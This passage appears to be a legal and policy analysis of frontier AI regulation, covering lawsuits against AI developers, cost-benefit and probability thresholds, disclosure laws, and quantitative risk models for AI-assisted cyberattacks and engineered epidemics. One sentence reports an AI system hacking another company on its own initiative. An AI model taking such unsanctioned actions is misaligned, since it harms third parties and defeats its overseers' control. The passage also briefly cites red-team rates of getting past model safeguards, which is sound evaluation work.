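Four nonprofit groups are already asking a court to stop AI companies from building new models, without any AI statute. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) reports that they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI on November 12. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) reports that they rely on California's unfair competition law. They say the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property, including computer systems, and they want the San Francisco court to bar them from developing or deploying any more models.

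The groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and warnings from technology executives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a one in four chance that AI development turns out very badly. Statements like this would make it harder for a developer to argue in court that the danger is speculative. But Amodei's estimate was about AI in general and does not show that any particular model is dangerous.

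The groups also say they had to divert money and staff to deal with AI threats. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted that kind of injury as grounds for an unfair competition suit, so these plaintiffs may avoid the standing problem that ended the challenges to the 2024 asbestos rule. Winning would be much harder. An order to stop all new models at five companies goes far beyond suspending one, and even before this suit, the lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were skeptical that anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster. Anthropic's draft would defeat their suit, because it would stop state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's language overriding state law.

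### Ten million deaths at long odds

A judge who weighs the harm from blocking a model has to compare it with the harm from releasing it. An auditor applying the FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risk would face a similar task. In recent years federal agencies have valued the prevention of one death at roughly $13 million. If the pessimistic expert in the invented case is right, the expected harm is

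10,000,000 deaths × 1/10,000 = 1,000 expected deaths

1,000 × $13 million = $13 billion

If the other nine are right, the model causes 10 expected deaths, valued at $130 million. The table compares both figures with three possible estimates of the model's benefits. The last column gives the probability at which expected harm would equal the benefits.

| Anticipated benefits | If the risk is 1 in 10,000 | If the risk is 1 in a million | Break-even probability |
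|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Fails | Fails | 1 in 1.3 million |
| $1 billion | Fails | Passes | 1 in 130,000 |
| $20 billion | Passes | Passes | 1 in 6,500 |

The developer would value everything people might do with the model at about $20 billion. The government would reply that customers could do most of those things with models already on sale, so the new one adds only $1 billion. The bill does not specify whether to count the total or only what the new model adds.

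If the benefits are $1 billion, whether the model passes depends on which expert is right. It can also depend on whether the auditor uses the median or the average of their estimates, both of which are respectable ways to summarize expert opinion. The model passes easily on the median estimate, which is 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 92,000 because the one high estimate outweighs the nine low ones. At that probability, the expected harm is $1.4 billion and the model fails.

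Experts might build such an estimate from several smaller ones. Suppose that two people seriously try to make the virus with the model's help, that half of those who try get past the safeguards, that the model raises their chance of success by one percentage point, and that 1 in 100 such viruses would kill ten million people:

2 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If each of these four figures were slightly less than a third as large, the result would be 1 in a million. Evaluators can test how often safeguards fail, and laboratory studies can give some idea of how much a model helps a novice. But no test shows how many people will try, or how often a homemade virus would spread around the world.

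A clean record is also weak evidence that a model's risk is very low. If 100 comparable models had each been in use without a disaster, a statistician could say with 95 percent confidence only that the risk was below about 3 percent per model. Showing with the same confidence that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 models without a disaster.

Even the dollar value placed on the deaths is uncertain. At $13 million each, ten million deaths come to $130 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. Agencies derive the $13 million from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. That figure may be much too low for a disaster that could bring down governments, and a higher one would favor blocking the model.

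The second magnet rule survived because its benefits exceeded its costs at every value the Commission tried. An AI regulator will seldom be able to show this, so it would need a judge willing to let it choose a value within the range. A judge who doesn't defer to the agency has no reason to allow that.

### A duty to publish and follow a framework

Under SB 53, California could not block the hypothetical model, but the attorney general could sue if the developer violated its own safety framework.

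Suppose the framework promises not to release a model if evaluators can get past its safeguards in more than 1 percent of attempts. They succeeded in 3 attempts out of 50, or 6 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent, they would succeed 3 or more times in 50 attempts only about 1.4 percent of the time. The state would have a good case without having to estimate the chance of an epidemic.

But if the framework promises only "appropriate safeguards," there is very little the state could prove the company violated. Bullock writes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. Precise commitments therefore expose a company to more legal risk than vague ones. They may still be worthwhile if they reassure customers or help the company show in a damages suit that it took reasonable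 care.

New York's financial regulator will have some power to issue rules that could require more detail, though Bullock doubts a state financial agency can closely supervise California software companies. Illinois will also require independent audits. According to the law firm Akerman, the core duties there take effect on January 1, 2028.

A fair criticism of this design is that it would not have stopped the release. In its defense, a court would only have to decide whether a company did what it said it would do, which courts do all the time. The published frameworks and incident reports could also give a later regulator the kind of evidence that EPA often lacked for chemicals.

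### Challenges to disclosure duties

A law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech, so it can violate the First Amendment even if the evidence of danger is good. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use. Under strict scrutiny, the default when a law dictates what someone must say, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. For commercial speech, courts may apply the *Central Hudson* test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The easiest test for the government to meet, from *Zauderer*, covers disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

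No court appears to have ruled on SB 53 or on the similar laws in New York and Illinois. The nearest case concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires AI developers to post a summary of their training data. xAI asked a federal court to suspend the law, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026. He reasoned that the law probably regulates commercial speech because the summaries help customers compare models, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

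Bernal then applied *Central Hudson* and concluded that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, though it had "a distinct possibility" of doing so. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals," which suggests the ruling depended partly on how xAI argued its case. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where California argues that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

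SB 53 is probably harder to defend than AB 2013, because a company needs judgment to assess whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe, but not to report the size and source of a dataset. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online services report on risks to children, because the law required them "to opine on and mitigate" those risks. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it also blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they handle subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI online safety bills amid free speech concerns* quotes a legislative analysis that called the decision "particularly instructive" for new bills.

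California has some good arguments. The *X Corp.* judges suggested that a state may require companies to publish policies they already have, and an SB 53 framework is largely such a policy, since each company chooses its own thresholds and describes them in its own words. SB 53 also does not make a company call its product dangerous, unlike the mandatory cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate. Courts struck down those warnings because scientists disagreed about the danger, as they do about AI catastrophes. The framework requirement therefore seems fairly likely to survive a challenge, and the required summaries of risk assessments seem less likely to.

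Developers could also argue that disclosure destroys their trade secrets and amounts to taking their property without compensation. SB 53 lets them redact trade secrets. LawAI, a legal research institute, says this weakens the claim, though it may also make the disclosures less useful.

### Is a model protected speech?

A developer whose model the government blocked would make a different First Amendment argument. It would say that the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, are speech, like some computer code, and that the government was censoring them in advance.

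Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an article about SB 1047, rejects this argument. It argues that people don't write model weights and can't read them. Developers build models to answer almost anything, so an answer need not express the views of the company or the user. On this view, the government blocks a dangerous model because of what the model does, just as it can ban outdoor fires in a dry year even if protesters want to burn effigies. Courts would then ask only whether the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and goes no further than necessary.

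The argument is persuasive for a model that helps people make viruses, but less so for models in general. Developers now train their models to have a particular character and favor particular values, which makes the output look somewhat more like an author's work. Users also have a right to receive information. Even the Lawfare article says that a ban on AI systems criticizing the government would be unconstitutional.

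Courts have only begun to consider whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway declined to treat it as such at an early stage. In August 2026, a California judge ruled that personalized feeds for minors are a "mirror" of users' own interests and not speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). That reasoning only partly applies to chatbots, because a chatbot's answer also depends on the user but contains new text.

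A narrow order would be easier for the government to defend. Suspending the whole model in the hypothetical case would also stop people from using it to write political essays. An order that allowed the release once the developer had blocked the model from helping with dangerous biology would restrict much less speech.

### Vagueness and delegation

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it requires or if officials can enforce it however they like. xAI made this argument against AB 2013, saying that the law did not define "dataset." Bernal noted that xAI had used the word with ease throughout its complaint. The law also listed twelve topics that a summary must cover, and xAI had not shown that it faced most of the ambiguities it described. A developer that discusses catastrophic risk in its own framework would likewise have difficulty claiming that it did not understand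 the term.

"Foreseeable and material" is much less precise than "dataset," but that matters less in a disclosure law such as SB 53. The original RAISE Act and SB 1047 were more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, because a developer who misjudged whether a risk was "unreasonable" could have faced a large penalty. They might still have survived, because in *Nash v. United States* (1913) the Supreme Court upheld a criminal antitrust law that made defendants estimate a matter of degree, which Justice Holmes wrote that the law often requires. Emergency orders are the least vulnerable, because nobody can violate one until the Secretary has described in writing what to stop.

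The threshold of 10^26 training operations is precise, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, more of those models will fall below the threshold. An agency can update a threshold set by regulation more easily than Congress can update one set by statute, but companies have more grounds to challenge the regulation.

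One ground for challenging the thresholds is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency makes decisions of vast economic importance. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section should survive such a challenge, since it expressly allows the Secretary to suspend a model. Commerce would have a weaker case if it tried to turn its rules for auditors into a general ban on releases. Bullock raised this concern about an earlier draft, noting that courts have grown skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly.

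A developer could also argue that Congress left a basic legislative choice to the agency by not specifying how likely a disaster must be. Justice Rehnquist took that view of OSHA's statute in the benzene case, but no other justice joined his opinion. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that Congress need not supply a "determinate criterion" for how much of a regulated harm is too much. The missing probability is therefore unlikely to invalidate the statute, though it will make individual decisions harder to justify.

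### Would they fail as the asbestos ban did?

Those who expect AI thresholds to fail can cite the asbestos case, which EPA lost even though everyone agreed that asbestos kills. The foam insulation ban failed when the estimated risk was between zero and 51 in a million, and most of the experts in the invented case would put the risk near the bottom of that range. In his message vetoing SB 1047, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, Governor Newsom said the state could not wait for a major catastrophe but objected to a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. A skeptical judge could object similarly to an order based on ten experts' guesses.

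The first argument that the thresholds would survive is that the law is more favorable than it was for EPA. EPA had to meet substantial evidence review and the least burdensome requirement, neither of which applies to a FRONTIER Act emergency order. EPA also wanted to end whole product lines permanently, whereas an emergency order suspends one developer's model for 90 days at a time. The Fifth Circuit itself has said that even a very remote possibility of an extremely severe injury can be unreasonable if the remedy is effective and inexpensive.

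The developer would argue that blocking its model is neither effective nor cheap. Blocking it may achieve little if a rival is about to release a similar model, and a delay could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The government would have a stronger case if it treated similar models alike.

The evidence also has different gaps. An AI regulator has no deaths to count, but it can test milder measures directly. Evaluators can run the same model with a stricter filter, or with access only for vetted users, and count how often it still gives dangerous help. These tests could supply the comparison that the Fifth Circuit found missing in 1991, though they would not establish the probability of an epidemic.

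The developer holds much of the evidence, as chemical makers often do. This could hurt the government, because the FRONTIER Act gives auditors access to the largest companies' records but appears to give Commerce no power to subpoena them. The developer could answer the government's 50 attempts with 5,000 of its own. But if it withheld its results, it would have little ground to object that the government had relied on a small sample. In the second magnet case, the Tenth Circuit let the Commission use imperfect data because industry had supplied nothing better.

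Models are also replaced much faster than chemicals. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and announced Fable 5.2 in November, while EPA spent ten years on asbestos. A developer facing a 90-day order may prefer to fix the model or release the next one instead of suing, so a legally weak threshold could stay in force unchallenged for years. The courts would then have few chances to decide what "material" means. The government would also have to keep its evidence current, because each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

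The lack of any record matters more for some dangers than for others. AI agents have already hacked government websites and businesses, and in July ChatGPT hacked another AI company on its own, according to Associated Press reporting cited by Australasian Lawyer. None of these attacks was a catastrophe, but a regulator that blocked a model for its hacking ability could use them to argue that a billion-dollar attack was foreseeable. To argue the same about an epidemic, it would have only evaluations and opinions. An order aimed at cyberattacks would therefore be easier to defend than one aimed at biological weapons, even though a biological attack could kill far more people.

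## Would probability limits make AI thresholds sturdier?

American AI laws and bills leave open how likely a catastrophe must be, and some researchers want regulators to set a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early and detailed case for "risk thresholds," which limit how likely a given harm may be. For example, a regulator might bar the release of any model that would raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points.

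A company could estimate each new model's risk and compare it with the limit directly, as companies in other industries usually do. But the three researchers thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to decide a release on their own. They mainly recommended using the limits to set capability thresholds:

1. A regulator or company decides how much risk is acceptable.
2. Researchers build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI capability to the harm and estimates how likely each step is.
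3. They work out what level of capability would push the risk over the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down.
4. The company tests its models for that capability and adds the safeguards once a model reaches it.

A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found was acceptable. The company can also set its limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so that it isn't accidentally strict about one and lax about the other.

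Companies have hardly begun to set such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

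### The British nuclear model

Koessler and colleagues cite British nuclear regulation as an example. A plant's risk is "unacceptable" if the plant gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. Below 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable." In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable," which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

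The rule for the middle band is a stricter version of the Hand formula. Under Hand's formula, an owner could leave out a precaution that costs £2 million and would prevent £1 million in expected harm. A British nuclear operator might still have to take it, because a cost of twice the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate.

The middle band is also very wide, since the risk at the top is 100 times the risk at the bottom. British regulators therefore still judge many plants by a qualitative standard, "reasonably practicable", which critics call vague. But under the numerical limits, no one can call a 1 in 1,000 risk reasonable.

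Nuclear engineers can estimate risk much more easily than people assessing AI, because they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate how often its parts break. An American study did this on a large scale in 1975, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). People can use a general-purpose AI model in far more ways than anyone can list, and attackers change their methods when defenses improve. A model can also contribute to harm anywhere, whereas a reactor mainly endangers people nearby.

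### From a test score to a probability

The most developed method for estimating AI risk comes from the nonprofit SaferAI and its collaborators. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing to espionage. For each, they estimated

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

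They first used case studies and data on past attacks to estimate these four quantities for attackers who use little or no AI. They also broke each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Every step must succeed, so small improvements at each one can greatly raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If an attack has five steps, each with a 60 percent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 8 percent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 80 percent, that figure rises to about 33 percent.

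To connect these chances to something measurable, the researchers took tasks from two public tests of hacking ability and asked experts how much an AI system that could solve a given task would help an attacker. For a ransomware attack on a small company, nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. A Monte Carlo simulation drew values at random from the experts' ranges many times and calculated the loss each time, producing a range of possible losses instead of a single figure.

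The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chances of success. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure supplied for attackers without it, which looks like a mistake.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model in place of human experts. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

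### An estimate for engineered epidemics

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that one person or a very small group will start an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model has six inputs: how many people have a given level of education, what share of them could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

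Righetti then supposed that AI had passed two tests. In the first, a controlled trial, it would have enabled an additional 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make an influenza virus. In the second, it would have helped people write attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The table shows medians, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses, if no new safeguards are added.

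| Estimate | Without these AI capabilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

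A laboratory trial could measure how many graduates can make a virus with AI's help, but not how many would want to. Righetti assumed that about 3 in 100 million capable science graduates would try each year without AI, and 6 in 100 million with it. If the true figures were ten times higher or lower, the result would rise or fall by almost as much.

A separate survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, gave results of similar size. It asked 46 experts to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, they put the risk at 1.25 percent, but only 0.4 percent if developers also protected their models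 against misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen their orders.

The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both groups were guessing about events with almost no precedent. In the same survey, most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but the institute and a partner found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

### Which limit?

Righetti estimates that AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, an annual risk of roughly 1.5 in a million for each person on Earth. Under the British nuclear limits, that would fall near the bottom of the middle band, slightly above "broadly acceptable" and far below "unacceptable."

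Limits on accidents that kill many people at once give the opposite answer. For transporting dangerous substances, Britain treats a yearly chance of more than 1 in 10,000 of 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. Righetti estimates that AI adds 0.85 percentage points of risk, which is 85 times that limit, and the epidemic would probably kill far more than 1,000 people. In this case, the kind of limit matters more than the uncertainty in the estimate. Limits for mass-casualty accidents fit AI catastrophes better because they don't average the deaths from one disaster over everyone alive.

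Industries also disagree about those limits. The annual probability they accept for an event that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, so a legislature could not simply copy an established figure.

Once a regulator has chosen a risk limit, it can use the model to calculate the matching capability threshold. Suppose it allows AI to add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. If the added risk rises roughly in proportion to the number of graduates AI enables, the capability threshold would be an additional 1.2 percent of graduates rather than 10 percent.

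Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive common thresholds for all companies from expected harm. They estimated that public access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. To keep that added damage below $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut the model's misuse to about 1.5 percent of what public access would allow.

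Many of the inputs, including how well restrictions work, were the researchers' own judgments. They also scaled their figures to an estimate that existing cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage, though the true amount could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the low end, public access would add about $14 billion. They ignored the help AI gives defenders, but calculated that the total would stay well above $1 billion even if defenders canceled out all the added harm from phishing and ordinary malware. Like the second magnet rule, the conclusion about public access holds despite the uncertainty, but the finding about restricted access is much less secure.

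The $1 billion comparison is approximate, because California's law counts the damage from a single incident while the estimate adds up many small crimes over a year. Anterola and colleagues based their proposed minimum threshold on a model's performance in a test rather than on money. A model would need stronger safeguards if it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network at least once. They proposed no number for biological weapons because they thought the evidence was too limited.

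### Are the numbers too uncertain to use?

Righetti's range with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, so the top is more than 80 times the bottom. A law that quoted only the median would give a false impression of precision. Adding detail to the model may not help, because each new input could be related to all the others. Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45. Most researchers treat the inputs as independent, even though an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Researchers also can't test their predictions against past catastrophes, because none has happened. Since they can model only some of the possible attacks, their totals may be too low.

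Supporters reply that leaving out the numbers does not remove the uncertainty. An official who calls a risk "material" must also guess how many people will attempt an attack, but nobody else can see that guess. With published numbers, experts can find the exact assumption they disagree about. Participants in the workshop also suggested comparing several models built on different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and aiming for the right order of magnitude. This works if the estimated risk is far above or below the limit, but not if it is close.

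*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses experts' guesses to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. But the commission can combine those guesses with decades of operating records.

Another problem is that the company that wants to release a model may also estimate its risk. It could understate the risk without falsifying anything. If the estimate came from multiplying five inputs, and the company chose a defensible but optimistic value for each that was half the best estimate, the result would be one thirty-second as large. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different outside experts estimate each step, so that no one person can steer the result, and letting regulators check the work or make their own estimates. Regulators would have to be involved anyway, because the estimate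 requires both companies' knowledge of what their models can do and governments' intelligence about terrorists and criminals.

### Added to what?

Terrorists and hackers were dangerous before AI, so it seems fair to count only the risk that a model adds, often called marginal risk. That increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths.

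It is hard to choose the baseline for a limit on added risk. Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic is 0.15 percent, and a regulator lets each new model add up to 0.1 percentage points to the risk from models already available. If ten models in a row each add 0.09 points, they all pass, but the yearly risk rises to 1.05 percent, seven times what it was. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. A company could also justify a reckless release by predicting that a rival was about to make one.

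One solution is to freeze the baseline. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological weapons does this, and the July FRONTIER Act would do much the same by disregarding what other AI models offer. But a frozen baseline gets harder to measure as AI becomes part of ordinary work. Researchers may have to recruit volunteers and forbid them to use AI to find out how well people manage without it. A frozen baseline can also make a new model look responsible for risk that older ones already created, and blocking the new model would not remove that risk. A regulator could also limit the total risk from all models, but would then have to decide which company should reduce its share.

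### The substitutes in use

Because risk is so hard to estimate, legislators and companies mostly measure something easier. Each substitute goes out of date in its own way.

| Measure | What it captures | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The computing work used to train a model | Developers learn to train equally capable models with less |
| Capability tests | What a model can do on chosen tasks | Models reach the highest scores, or do better with more computing power |
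| Comparison with existing tools | How much help a model adds | The existing tools improve, or people without AI become hard to find |
| Risk estimate | How likely a harm is and how severe | Attackers, defenses and models change |

Training compute is the measure least directly tied to risk, but a company can predict it before training starts. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend it only as a first filter, to identify models that need a closer look. The European Union's threshold for models with systemic risk is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American figure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises legislators to provide a way to replace the measure itself, not just update the number.

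Counting training operations also misses the computing power people use when they run a model. In the simulated network attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) improved models' results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off. A threshold therefore has to specify the token budget, because a model could fail a capability test on a small budget and pass it on a larger one.

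Capability tests are a closer proxy for risk than compute is, but they quickly become too easy to be useful. By the time of the 2026 threshold study, models were already solving about 93 percent of Cybench, one of the two tests Murray and colleagues used. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, so that threshold no longer distinguishes among the most capable models.

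A limit on risk itself should last longer, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster means the same thing whatever the technology. The risk estimates would still need updating as the technology changes, and someone would have to pay for that work. A legislature could write the limit into law and let an agency update the tests, so the agency could change a test without reopening the debate over how much risk is acceptable.

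### A number in front of a judge

A probability limit would give an AI regulator a stated level of risk to work from, which OSHA had in its one-in-a-thousand benchmark and EPA lacked for asbestos. But it would also give a developer a precise figure to challenge. Suppose a law banned releases that would raise the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic above 0.5 percent. Righetti's median of 1.0 percent and the reviewers' 0.6 percent both exceed the limit, but their ranges extend well below it, so a developer would need to cast doubt on only one or two inputs. The Commission's cancer estimate for foam insulation was vulnerable in the same way. If the law instead banned releases that posed a "material risk," the government could rely on the test results and experts' reasoning without defending an exact probability.

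Legislators could reduce this danger by also specifying how to make the estimate. Congress could set the limit itself, since an agency's figure is easier to challenge. The law could state who makes the estimate, whether the median or the top of the estimated range is compared with the limit, and which side loses if the range includes the limit. A court would then mainly check whether the regulator had followed the method and had evidence for its inputs.

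The choice between the median and the top of the range would often determine whether a limit was exceeded. Jackson and colleagues think enforcing a limit may require cautious, upper-end estimates. But for engineered epidemics, the top of Righetti's range is 1.4 percent even without the AI capabilities, so a 0.5 percent limit on total risk would be exceeded before any model added to it. Using the median would avoid that result but ignore a substantial chance that the risk was much higher.

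A probability limit would be easier to defend if crossing it did not automatically block a release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing it could instead require the company to notify a regulator, run more tests or ask for permission. An uncertain estimate is a much better reason to order another test than to take a product off the market. The D.C. Circuit recognized this when it let EPA order tests of chemicals that only "may" pose an unreasonable risk.
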